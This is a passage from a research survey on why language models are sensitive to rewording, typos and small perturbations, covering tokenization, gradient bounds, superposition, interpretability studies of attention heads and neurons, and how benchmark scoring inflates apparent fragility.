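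The differences that remain can still change the answer. Jain and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic checks. The model failed more often with retokenized prompts than with normal ones, but it also solved a few problems that it had not solved with the normal prompt.

With the same number of attempts, the model solved more problems from prompts with typos than from retokenized ones, even though typos change the spelling as well as the tokens. Jain and colleagues suggest that changing the visible text leads the model to try a wider range of solutions. The comparison may also have favoured typos. The researchers made typos only in the plain-English description of each problem, but they describe no such limit for retokenization, which also lengthened the prompts more. The experiment shows that splitting alone can cause errors, but it doesn't show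 how much of a typo's harm comes from splitting.

*TokSuite* (2025) compares 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizer, so any differences in their robustness must come from the tokenizer. Models that read text byte by byte (roughly letter by letter in English) coped better with noise in multilingual text and with words broken into fragments. A tokenizer's design could matter more than its vocabulary size, and one English-only tokenizer did better than larger multilingual ones on some perturbations.

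Word splitting cannot explain every failure, though. Yang and colleagues changed a review's predicted sentiment from positive to negative by replacing "the" with "of". Both words are among the most common in English, and BERT has a single token for each.

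## Mathematical accounts of why similar inputs give different outputs

Swapping "the" for "of" changes one input token vector, and the later layers turn that change into a different label. Two lines of mathematical work try to explain how. One derives bounds on how much the output can change when a hidden state changes. The other studies which patterns a network learns and how it packs them into its hidden states, to explain why some small changes affect the output far more than others.

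### A limit on the change in probability

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu treat the part of a model above a given layer as a function. Its input is the hidden state $h$ at that layer, and its output is the log probability of a particular next token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Two prompts with the same meaning produce hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, with difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$.

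Unlike words, hidden states can vary continuously, so calculus applies to them. The gradient $g$ records how fast the log probability changes as each number in $h_0$ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion follows that slope in a straight line from $h_0$ to $h_1$:

$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) = g \cdot \Delta h + \text{remainder}$$

For small distances the remainder shrinks with the square of the distance, and Liu and Chu drop it. The product $g \cdot \Delta h$ equals $\|g\| \, \|\Delta h\| \cos\theta$, where the bars denote a vector's length and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, which gives the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

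$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \|g\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

Suppose the gradient has length 0.02 and the two hidden states are 70 apart. The log probability can then change by up to 0.02 × 70 = 1.4, so the probability can change by a factor of up to $e^{1.4}$, or about four. A token with a probability of 0.20 could rise to 0.81 or fall to 0.05. If the states were only 1 apart, the probability could change by no more than about 2% of its value.

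### Distances between equivalent prompts

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 next-word models with up to 4 billion weights, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into 12 templates. Some templates gave only the question and options followed by "Answer:", while others began "You are a very helpful AI assistant" or asked for a reply of A, B, C or D.

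In Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights), the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too slowly to offset this growth, so the limit rose, as it did across the layers of every other model tested.

Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The average distance between images of the same class fell through the first three of the network's four stages, and versions of the network with tighter clusters in the third stage classified more accurately. They conclude that the classifier works by drawing similar inputs together, whereas language models push equivalent prompts apart and so have to learn each wording separately.

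However, the two sets of distances are not comparable. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. Their formula for the language models uses the plain difference between hidden states, and a distance of 70 would be impossible if those hidden states had also been scaled to length 1.

Two hidden states can move farther apart while their directions stay equally similar, because hidden states get longer from layer to layer. For example, two vectors at an angle of 41 degrees are 0.7 apart if both have length 1, and 70 apart if both have length 100. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Heimersheim and Turner that the length of hidden states grows exponentially in several models. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple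 reason for the growth. Each layer adds its output to a running total. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the total has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so a later layer has to add a longer vector to have the same influence.

The extra length also has little effect on what the next layer computes because, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, each layer rescales its input to a standard size, which discards the original length. Liu and Chu's argument therefore still partly holds. If all hidden states double in length, distances double but gradients roughly halve, so their product stays about the same. This means growing length doesn't explain why the limit rose, though it does undermine the claim that language models scatter inputs that an image classifier would cluster.

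A fair test would compare angles and include prompts with different meanings, because a distance of 70 would count as close if unrelated prompts were 200 apart. The classifier's distances also rose again in its fourth stage, just before the output, so even there the clustering did not last.

### Whether the limit explains the sensitivity

Even when the limit is high, the size of the change depends on the direction of $\Delta h$. If $\Delta h$ is at right angles to the gradient, the log probability does not change to first order, however far apart the states are. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would make the change in the example above about 0.03 instead of 1.4. The differences between real prompts are not random, so the actual angle has to be measured. On ParaRel, BERT gave consistent answers about capitals even though its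 hidden states clustered by wording.

Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with a random digit as the next token instead of an option letter. The limit was higher for digits, but their log probabilities changed much less from prompt to prompt.

The limit can also be too low because it leaves out the remainder. Suppose a model gives an option the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is one of the numbers in $h$. At $p = 0.98$, the slope of $\log p$ is $1 - p = 0.02$. If $s$ then falls by 70, the formula allows a change of 1.4, but the log probability falls by about 66, because the slope is small where the model is confident and grows as $s$ falls. A guaranteed limit would need the largest gradient on the line between the two states. Liu and Chu justify dropping the remainder by arguing that equivalent prompts lie close together, but they explain prompt sensitivity by arguing that these prompts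 lie far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

Another reason not to read much into the rise across layers is that the limits at all layers apply to the same quantity, the change in the final log probability. If they all held, only the lowest limit would matter, and a high limit in the last layer would not make the output more sensitive.

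### Two checks against behaviour

Liu and Chu compared the limit, averaged over layers, with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This score is the average share of prompt pairs in which one prompt leads to the right answer and the other does not. Within each model family, models with higher limits tended to have higher scores. But each family has only two or three models, and these also differ in size and accuracy, either of which could affect both the limit and the score.

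In a more direct test, they forced the distance to zero by replacing one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt. They let the remaining layers finish the computation and compared the result with the equivalent prompt's normal output. The table gives the average difference for Qwen1.5 (4 billion weights) on one set of science questions.

| Layer at which they replaced the state | Difference in log probability | As a factor |
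|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all eleven models, and more so at deeper layers. This is causal evidence that the hidden state carries much of the effect of the wording. It is weaker evidence that distance causes the effect, because the replacement copies everything in the second prompt's state, including anything the model has already computed about the answer. Almost any account of prompt sensitivity would predict that copying all of this makes the outputs more alike.

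With $\Delta h = 0$ the formula predicts no change, but the probability still differed between the two wordings by a factor of two to five. This is probably because $h$ is the vector at the last position only. Later layers also use the vectors at other positions, which still differ between the wordings, so the output does not depend on $h$ alone.

### Which changes move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu measured how far different kinds of perturbation moved the hidden state. In most cases typos moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. They attribute this order to how much each change disrupts the tokens. Replacing at most three words is a mild paraphrase, so a full rewording might rank higher.

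They also edited the template by replacing one word with a synonym or shifting words to other positions. Moving a whole instruction to the start had more effect than a slight shift. The main text reports that shifts moved the state further than synonyms did, but the appendix reports the opposite for every model, so it is unclear which matters more.

Finally, they calculated how much of the variation in the next token's raw score came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that BERT's predictions depend heavily on the template. Some of this effect may have little to do with understanding the question. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the next token is likely to be a letter, but a prompt that ends with the last option could continue in many ways, so the letter's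 probability can fall even if the model still ranks the same option first.

### Useful patterns that are easy to disrupt

Attacks do much more damage than random changes partly because of the angle between $\Delta h$ and the gradient. The change in output reaches its limit when the two vectors point the same way, and an attacker searches for a change that nearly aligns them. A complete explanation must also include why a network's output depends so strongly on directions that people barely notice.

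For images, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this to the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is at least some positive number $\rho$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

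$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose one feature matches the label on 90% of inputs and another matches on 80%. Their usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can flip the first feature on any input, its worst-case value is −1. If the attacker can make the second mismatch the label on only a further 10% of inputs, its worst-case value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training favors the first feature because it optimizes only usefulness, and a classifier that relies on that feature is accurate but fragile.

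Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building two kinds of training set. For the first, they altered each photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the new classes. For the second set, they kept only the features used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the fragility depended on the data as well as the training method.

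In text, a word such as "contrived" could be a similar pattern. It is useful evidence of a bad review but easy to remove, as when TextFooler replaced it with "engineered". Unlike the pixel patterns, this clue makes sense to people.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the fragile patterns are. They took images containing only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier and used them to train networks in other ways. In one, the network fills in hidden patches of a picture, much as BERT fills in hidden words. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On a set of small photographs, the worst of four kinds of training reached 31% of the accuracy it achieved with natural images. With robust features, the worst reached 79% of its accuracy with natural images. Adversarial examples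 made for a network trained one way also rarely worked on networks trained another way.

If the same is true of text, many of the shortcuts that attacks disrupt would come from training on labels, and fewer from pre-training. That would fit PAT's success against a BiLSTM that had none of BERT's weights. But the images came from a supervised classifier's features, so the comparison favours supervised training. A model trained to fill in blanks could also learn fragile patterns.

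### More features than dimensions

The second account concerns how a network stores its features. A hidden state with $m$ numbers has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. It costs little as long as few features are active at once, but an active feature also slightly changes the readings of the features whose directions overlap with its own. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

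$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is called interference.

A hypothetical classifier sorts news articles into five topics using a hidden state of two numbers. It places the topics 72 degrees apart on a circle and picks the one with the highest score. One article contains 1.0 units of evidence for sport and 0.8 for business, so "sport" is correct. Someone then adds a passing mention of a minister, which adds 0.15 units of evidence for politics.

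| Topic | Direction | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0° | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Business | 72° | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| Politics | 144° | 0 | −0.56 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| Science | 216° | 0 | −1.46 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Music | 288° | 0 | −0.34 | 0 | −0.46 |

The classifier now outputs "business", although sport still has the most evidence. The politics direction is close to business and points largely away from sport, so mentioning the minister raises the business score and lowers the sport score. A unit of evidence for politics shifts the balance towards business by 1.12, while a unit of evidence for business shifts it by only 0.69. If there were five dimensions and the five directions were at right angles, each score would equal its evidence, and mentioning the minister would not change the output.

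*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed superposition as a cause of adversarial examples, after finding that as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that it may be the main cause. They explain that networks can learn to ignore weak interference by subtracting a small amount from each reading, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly so that their effects add up.

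Researchers tested whether storing more features makes a network more vulnerable to small input changes. Their networks had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more of them. Vulnerability rose with the number stored, apart from a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on inputs altered to cause errors reduced the number of features they stored.

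The evidence from ResNet18, a realistic image classifier, is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not set its level of superposition, so they compared versions that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs hidden states from a small number of active features. The autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. This result shows at most that robustness affects superposition, and some other property of robust networks might instead explain the smaller errors.

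### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best attack should look like. In a network that turns an input $x$ into $h = Wx$ and scores class $j$ as $w_j \cdot h$, the most efficient small change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to

$$W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

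A change in this direction reaches the Cauchy-Schwarz limit exactly. In the news example, it adds evidence for politics and removes evidence for music. Attacks found by a standard search program closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct answer.

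The same experiments suggest why an attack on one model often works on another. When features occurred independently in the training data, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into similar arrangements. Shared training data could therefore make two models vulnerable to the same inputs even if they have no weights in common.

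Experiments on image classifiers supported the account only in part. When Stevinson and colleagues forced ten classes through a layer of two numbers, interference between the classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that robustness to attacks nevertheless stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Interference between classes in that layer therefore can't be the main reason the wider networks were vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

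Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against the simple version of the theory that superposition causes vulnerability. They counted the features in image classifiers with a measure that gives little weight to rarely used ones. Four equally active features count as four, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The theory predicts that training on attacked images should reduce this count. The count fell by up to 60% in some networks trained on ten classes, but on two-class tasks it rose to as much as double. Networks with spare capacity seemed to gain robustness by adding features. The count depends on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers the features, and the study doesn't settle whether superposition affects robustness or the reverse.

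*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, and made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak. The weak features stood in for non-robust ones. When trained on attacked inputs, the network dropped exactly those 70. On this account, robust training removes non-robust features, and the network needs less superposition because it has fewer features to represent.

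The set-up makes that result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. The size of the attack was a tenth of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features, so by a rough calculation the attack was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take. Storing features that an attack could swamp would have helped the network little. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, the weak features also did not have to predict a label.

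None of these experiments on robustness used a language model. Stevinson and colleagues point out that superposition is unavoidable in a language model's output layer, because one version of Llama 3 has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens but hidden states of only 4,096 numbers. This does not show that superposition causes the errors on reworded text. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount in the most damaging direction, but can move a text only in the directions that real word changes produce. Even so, with five synonyms for each of ten words, an attacker can choose from about 60 million versions of a sentence, and a few might come close to the most damaging direction. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether successful word substitutions in a language model activate many weak, unrelated features. Attacks did this in ResNet18, where the strongest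 attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage.

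## What happens inside the model when the wording changes

Experiments on superposition have not yet explained why language models fail on reworded text. Other researchers have looked for the cause in language models themselves by recording and altering what individual components do as a prompt changes. They found that in some failures, the components that produce the right answer still respond, but too weakly.

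### Reading internal activity and replacing it

An attention head outputs a vector of the same length as the hidden state, so researchers can compare it with the vector for every word in the vocabulary, just as the model does with its final hidden state when it predicts a word. The highest-scoring words indicate what the head contributes. This technique, called the logit lens, misses information that the model stores in a form unrelated to particular words.

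Activation patching tests how a model's internal activity affects its output by copying some of that activity from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and stores the hidden states. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Finally, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the stored one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", replacing that state was enough to change the answer.

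A successful patch doesn't show where the difference between two prompts began. Copying the hidden state at the last position of the last layer always transfers the prediction "Paris", because the model computes its prediction from that state.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both techniques in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* to study why a model's accuracy differs between equivalent prompts. When they asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) for the antonyms of the same words, it was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others.

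The study compared two styles of prompt. Instructions describe the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while worked examples only illustrate it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The study covered 13 models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights and 17 simple tasks, such as naming capitals, forming plurals and translating single words. Most tasks had six wordings of the instruction.

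Some heads, which the researchers call lexical task heads, produced words that named the task. In Llama 3.1, one head in layer 16 produced "cities" for both prompts about Japan, "companies" for a question about who makes a car, and "countries" for a question about a national park. Another group, the retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

A head counted as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts of one style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words was on a list of words for the task. This threshold is low, and a head could meet it by copying "city" from the instruction. But the worked examples don't contain the word "city", and on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles. This comparison used only prompts the model answered correctly.

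Yang, Li and colleagues tested whether the lexical task heads affect performance by averaging the heads' activity over many prompts and patching it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", at various strengths. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activity came from instructions or from worked examples. Activity from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so other components must also represent the task. Earlier studies had found one such group, function-vector heads, which are mostly different for instructions and for examples and overlap little with the lexical task heads.

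### Weak signals and the Bluesmobile

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. Adding worked examples also strengthened these heads, and in 14 of the 17 tasks their number or strength rose with accuracy. The heads may not be the cause of the higher accuracy, since a clearer prompt might increase both.

The researchers therefore took failed prompts and replaced the heads' activity with a scaled-up average of their activity on successful prompts. This corrected some answers. More retrieval heads then produced the right word, which suggests that the task signal guides the search for the answer.

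But a strong enough signal can override many things, so fixing an error by amplifying a signal doesn't prove that a weak signal caused it. In a coding test, Yang, Li and colleagues amplified the "Python" heads while the model was completing a JavaScript program. At low strength, the model continued in JavaScript. At moderate strength, it switched to Python 90% of the time, and at high strength it repeated the word "Python".

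One of their examples is the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. Asked who makes it, the model should answer "Dodge", but it sometimes answers "The Blues Brothers". According to the researchers, the retrieval heads can supply many things connected with the car, and the task signal narrows them down to the maker. If the signal is too weak, the model gives the strongest association, which is the film. This is the word association that Kassner and Schütze described, but here the model can also answer correctly when the task signal is strong enough.

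The model also failed on the same car in a different way. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America". Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its maker and its country of origin, but "Siri: Apple" fits only the maker, so "America" is wrong. Prompts containing the missile activated the heads for naming a maker less, and those for naming a country more, than prompts that used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google". The researchers measured this activity but did not alter it, so the evidence that the competing task of naming a country caused the error is correlational.

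Their second test of ambiguity is less convincing. The model had to pick a number from a pair, following examples. When the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, only the rule "pick the even number" fitted, and the model chose the even number 94% of the time. When they were [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, accuracy fell to zero. But those examples fit "pick the first number" just as well, so a model that follows this rule has not made an error.

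Models without instruction fine-tuning also have lexical task heads. They have fewer for most tasks, but the heads are largely the same ones and have comparable effects. Pre-training therefore seems to create the mechanism, including its dependence on how strongly a prompt activates it.

The study provides less evidence about small perturbations, because it mostly compares styles and templates and does not follow a single synonym or typo through the model. Its tasks are also easy to name in a word. On three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, activating the heads recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

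### Following a few changed words

Some studies from 2026 trace the effects of smaller edits. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four models with 4 to 14 billion weights to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with policy statements such as "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry". Some edits reversed a statement's meaning, for instance by changing "able" to "unable", while others kept it, such as making the sentence passive.

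The researchers counted how often a model took the wrong side after an edit, such as agreeing with both a statement and its opposite. They included only pairs in which it took a clear side both times. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, this error rate ranged from 3.5% to 27%, depending on the type of edit. Replacing "request" with "make a request" had almost no effect on any of the models.

Huang and colleagues then patched the hidden state at the final position from the original statement into the run on the edited one. Patching middle and late layers restored the original rating best, with a similar pattern for both kinds of edit. But for edits that reversed the meaning, they used only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its rating, so those results trace the effect of a word that the model handled correctly. Late patches at the final position are also bound to restore the rating,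 and they acknowledge that their method does not show where the shift begins.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) traced the effect of a paraphrase to a single feature in MedGemma, a model that answers questions about X-rays. For one image, MedGemma answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", although both ask about fluid around the lungs. Between the first question and the second, the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" fell from 8.75 to −0.625. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that the activation of one feature in layer 17 had risen from 0 to 268.

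Undoing the change in that feature raised the difference to 2.0, so the model answered yes again. This recovered 28% of the shift, or (2.0 + 0.625)/9.375, compared with an average of 8% for ten other features. But the researchers had picked those ten from features that barely changed between the two questions, so the comparison is weak.

It is also unclear what the feature represents. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. On another image, its value was above 300 for questions about presence and zero for questions about ruling a finding out. Yet it was also zero for "Is there pleural effusion?", which is a question about presence. The researchers present the result as a case study and expect other features to contribute.

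### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Besides attention heads, each layer has a part that processes every position separately, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called neurons. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons and heads that respond specifically to typos. They tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion weights by giving each a definition, such as "a young swan", and asking for the word, "cygnet". They used only definitions that the model had answered correctly, and inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan".

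To separate the effect of the typo from that of the changed tokens, the researchers made a third version with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one, such as "y" and "oung" for "young". They scored each neuron $n$ by its average activity $s_n$ in the three versions:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}}, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

A neuron that averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.5 on split text scores 0.4. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores counted as typo neurons.

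Tsuji and colleagues scored each attention head by how evenly it spread its attention over the text, and selected the 1.5% of heads whose scores changed most when there was a typo. These heads spread their attention more widely with the typo, which suggests that they draw on the wider context instead of a few particular tokens.

They then disabled these components in three Gemma 2 models and, for comparison, disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen ones. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on clean text, followed by accuracy with one typo.

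| Disabled | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% / 86% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 95% |
| Random neurons | 98% / 87% | 99% / 96% | 98% / 94% |
| Typo neurons | 84% / 73% | 93% / 90% | 96% / 91% |
| Random heads | 87% / 80% | 80% / 76% | 35% / 33% |
| Typo heads | 81% / 75% | 89% / 81% | 69% / 67% |

Typo neurons matter more than random ones, but they don't seem to specialise in typos. Disabling them lowered accuracy on clean text at least as much as on text with a typo (in the smallest model, by 16 points on clean text and 13 on text with a typo). Tsuji and colleagues infer that these neurons also process ordinary grammar and word forms.

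In the two larger models, random heads mattered more than typo heads. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the drop to 35% may have occurred because the random selection happened to include a few vital heads.

Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 all had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the early and late layers use nearby letters and words to repair typos, and that the middle layers use the wider context. They base this on other studies of what the layers do, and did not vary the context themselves.

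Inputs that a model answered correctly despite a typo activated more typo neurons about a quarter to a third of the way through the layers than inputs it got wrong. In the two larger models, the inputs answered wrongly activated more typo neurons in the earliest layers. Some typo neurons may therefore repair the damage while others only respond to it, and the method does not distinguish between them.

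In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested how damage to a prompt affects the model at different layers. They shuffled the letters of words or replaced words with function words, then patched the damaged run by copying in hidden states from the undamaged prompt, one position at a time. In the early layers, patching the damaged words had the most effect. In later layers, patching the undamaged words had more effect, and by the last layers nearly all the effect came from patching the final position.

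The start and end of this pattern follow from how the models work, since at first only the damaged words differ and at the end only the final position feeds the prediction. The main finding is the depth at which the influence moves from the damaged positions to others. In a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, this happened by the third or fourth layer. After that, restoring the damaged positions had almost no effect, because other positions already contained the error or the information needed to correct it.

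Garg and Beck also measured the remainder that Liu and Chu dropped from their formula for the change in output. They moved the hidden state in steps from its undamaged value to its damaged one and compared the actual change in the right answer's score with the formula's straight-line prediction. The prediction was accurate a quarter of the way along. Over the full distance, its error in the last layer was six to eight times as large for inputs the model got wrong as for those it got right. The formula is therefore least accurate for the failures it is meant to explain. Some of this gap is expected, because a wrong answer usually means the right answer's score has changed a lot.

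### Disturbing attention directly

A changed word might cause errors by redirecting attention, if small changes in attention can flip an answer. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can, using HackAttend, an attack that leaves the text unchanged and blocks some of the attention connections between positions. It uses gradients to find the connections that matter most and blocks 1% of them in each head it attacks. If the answer doesn't change, it goes on to other heads and layers.

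The researchers attacked BERT after fine-tuning it separately for four tasks. As a baseline, they chose the layers, heads and connections at random.

| Task | Accuracy before | Success, random choice | Success, HackAttend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dialogues (DREAM) | 64.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.6% | 88.4% | 99.9% |
| Logical reasoning (ReClor) | 51.8% | 77.9% | 100% |
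| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 93.9% | 0.6% | 27.4% |

The abstract reports a success rate of 98%, but HackAttend succeeded only 27.4% of the time on sentiment. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on individual keywords, while the other tasks depend more on attention. BERT was also much less accurate on the other three tasks. On HellaSwag, guessing among the four options would score 25%, so many of BERT's correct answers were probably guesses that almost any disturbance could flip. The high success rate of random choices fits this explanation.

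HackAttend also doesn't show that changed words disturb attention in this way. It chooses which connections to block, whereas someone who changes a word also changes that word's vector and can't control which connections shift. TextFooler, which substitutes words, made BERT fail on about 87% of the short film reviews BERT had classified correctly. This is a far higher rate than HackAttend achieved on similar reviews, which suggests that word substitution works partly by other means.

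Liong and colleagues give one example of a word swap. BERT classified "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" as positive, but switched to negative when an attack replaced "solid" with "hard", which is less clearly praise. One head's attention map differs between the two sentences, but the researchers did not patch the original attention back in to see whether this restored the positive label, so the difference may not have caused the error.

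### Wrong answers despite the right information

In some failures, the right answer is present inside the model but does not reach the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) on a counting task in which the right answer was 10. Of five wordings of the instruction, two produced 10, two produced 8 and one produced 14. For the wording that produced 14, the logit lens gave 10 as the leading number in the hidden state entering layer 26, near the end of the model, so the model had reached the right count and then replaced it. But the logit lens does not capture everything, because with another wording it gave 8 as the leading number at that point and the model still answered 10.

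*Hallucination-R1* describes a similar change in the later layers for a few paraphrased questions. For a question whose answer was "Greek", one paraphrase led to "film" and another to "English". The original and the paraphrases differed little in the early and middle layers, and the preference for a wrong word appeared only in the later ones. These are selected examples, and the paper does not test them by patching.

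Behavioural tests can provide only inconclusive evidence of such hidden knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that some wordings fail to retrieve what a model has stored, but the results would look the same if the model had guessed correctly with one wording.

The repairs by Yang, Li and colleagues provide better evidence because the activity they patched in was an average over many prompts. It could contain the idea of a company, but not the fact that Dodge made the Bluesmobile. If the model then answers a failed prompt correctly, the fact must have come from the model itself. The model could still be right by luck on tasks with few possible answers, such as naming an athlete's sport, where a push towards sports in general will sometimes produce the right one. Luck is much less likely for capitals and car makers, so in those cases the model probably already had the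 fact and the original wording failed to retrieve it.

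## How sensitive recent large models are, and how much is measurement error

A model can give the right answer and still be marked wrong because the scoring program was written to accept a different format. Researchers who compare accuracy across prompt wordings will count this error as sensitivity to the prompt. How fragile recent models seem therefore depends on how researchers score the answers as well as how they alter the questions.

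### Early tests of large models

PromptBench (2023) imitated users' mistakes by changing characters, words and sentences in prompts. Changes to words reduced performance the most, according to the summary in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026). Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found that accuracy varied widely between formats in both large and small models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites their conclusion that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model.

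*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites two more results from 2024. Mizrahi and colleagues gave 20 models paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks, and the ranking of the models depended on the paraphrase. Bowen Cao and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chatbot scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with its best. The gap between the best and worst prompts tends to grow with the number of prompts tried, so it is a poor measure of the effect of a typical rewording.

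### Fifteen ways to alter a question

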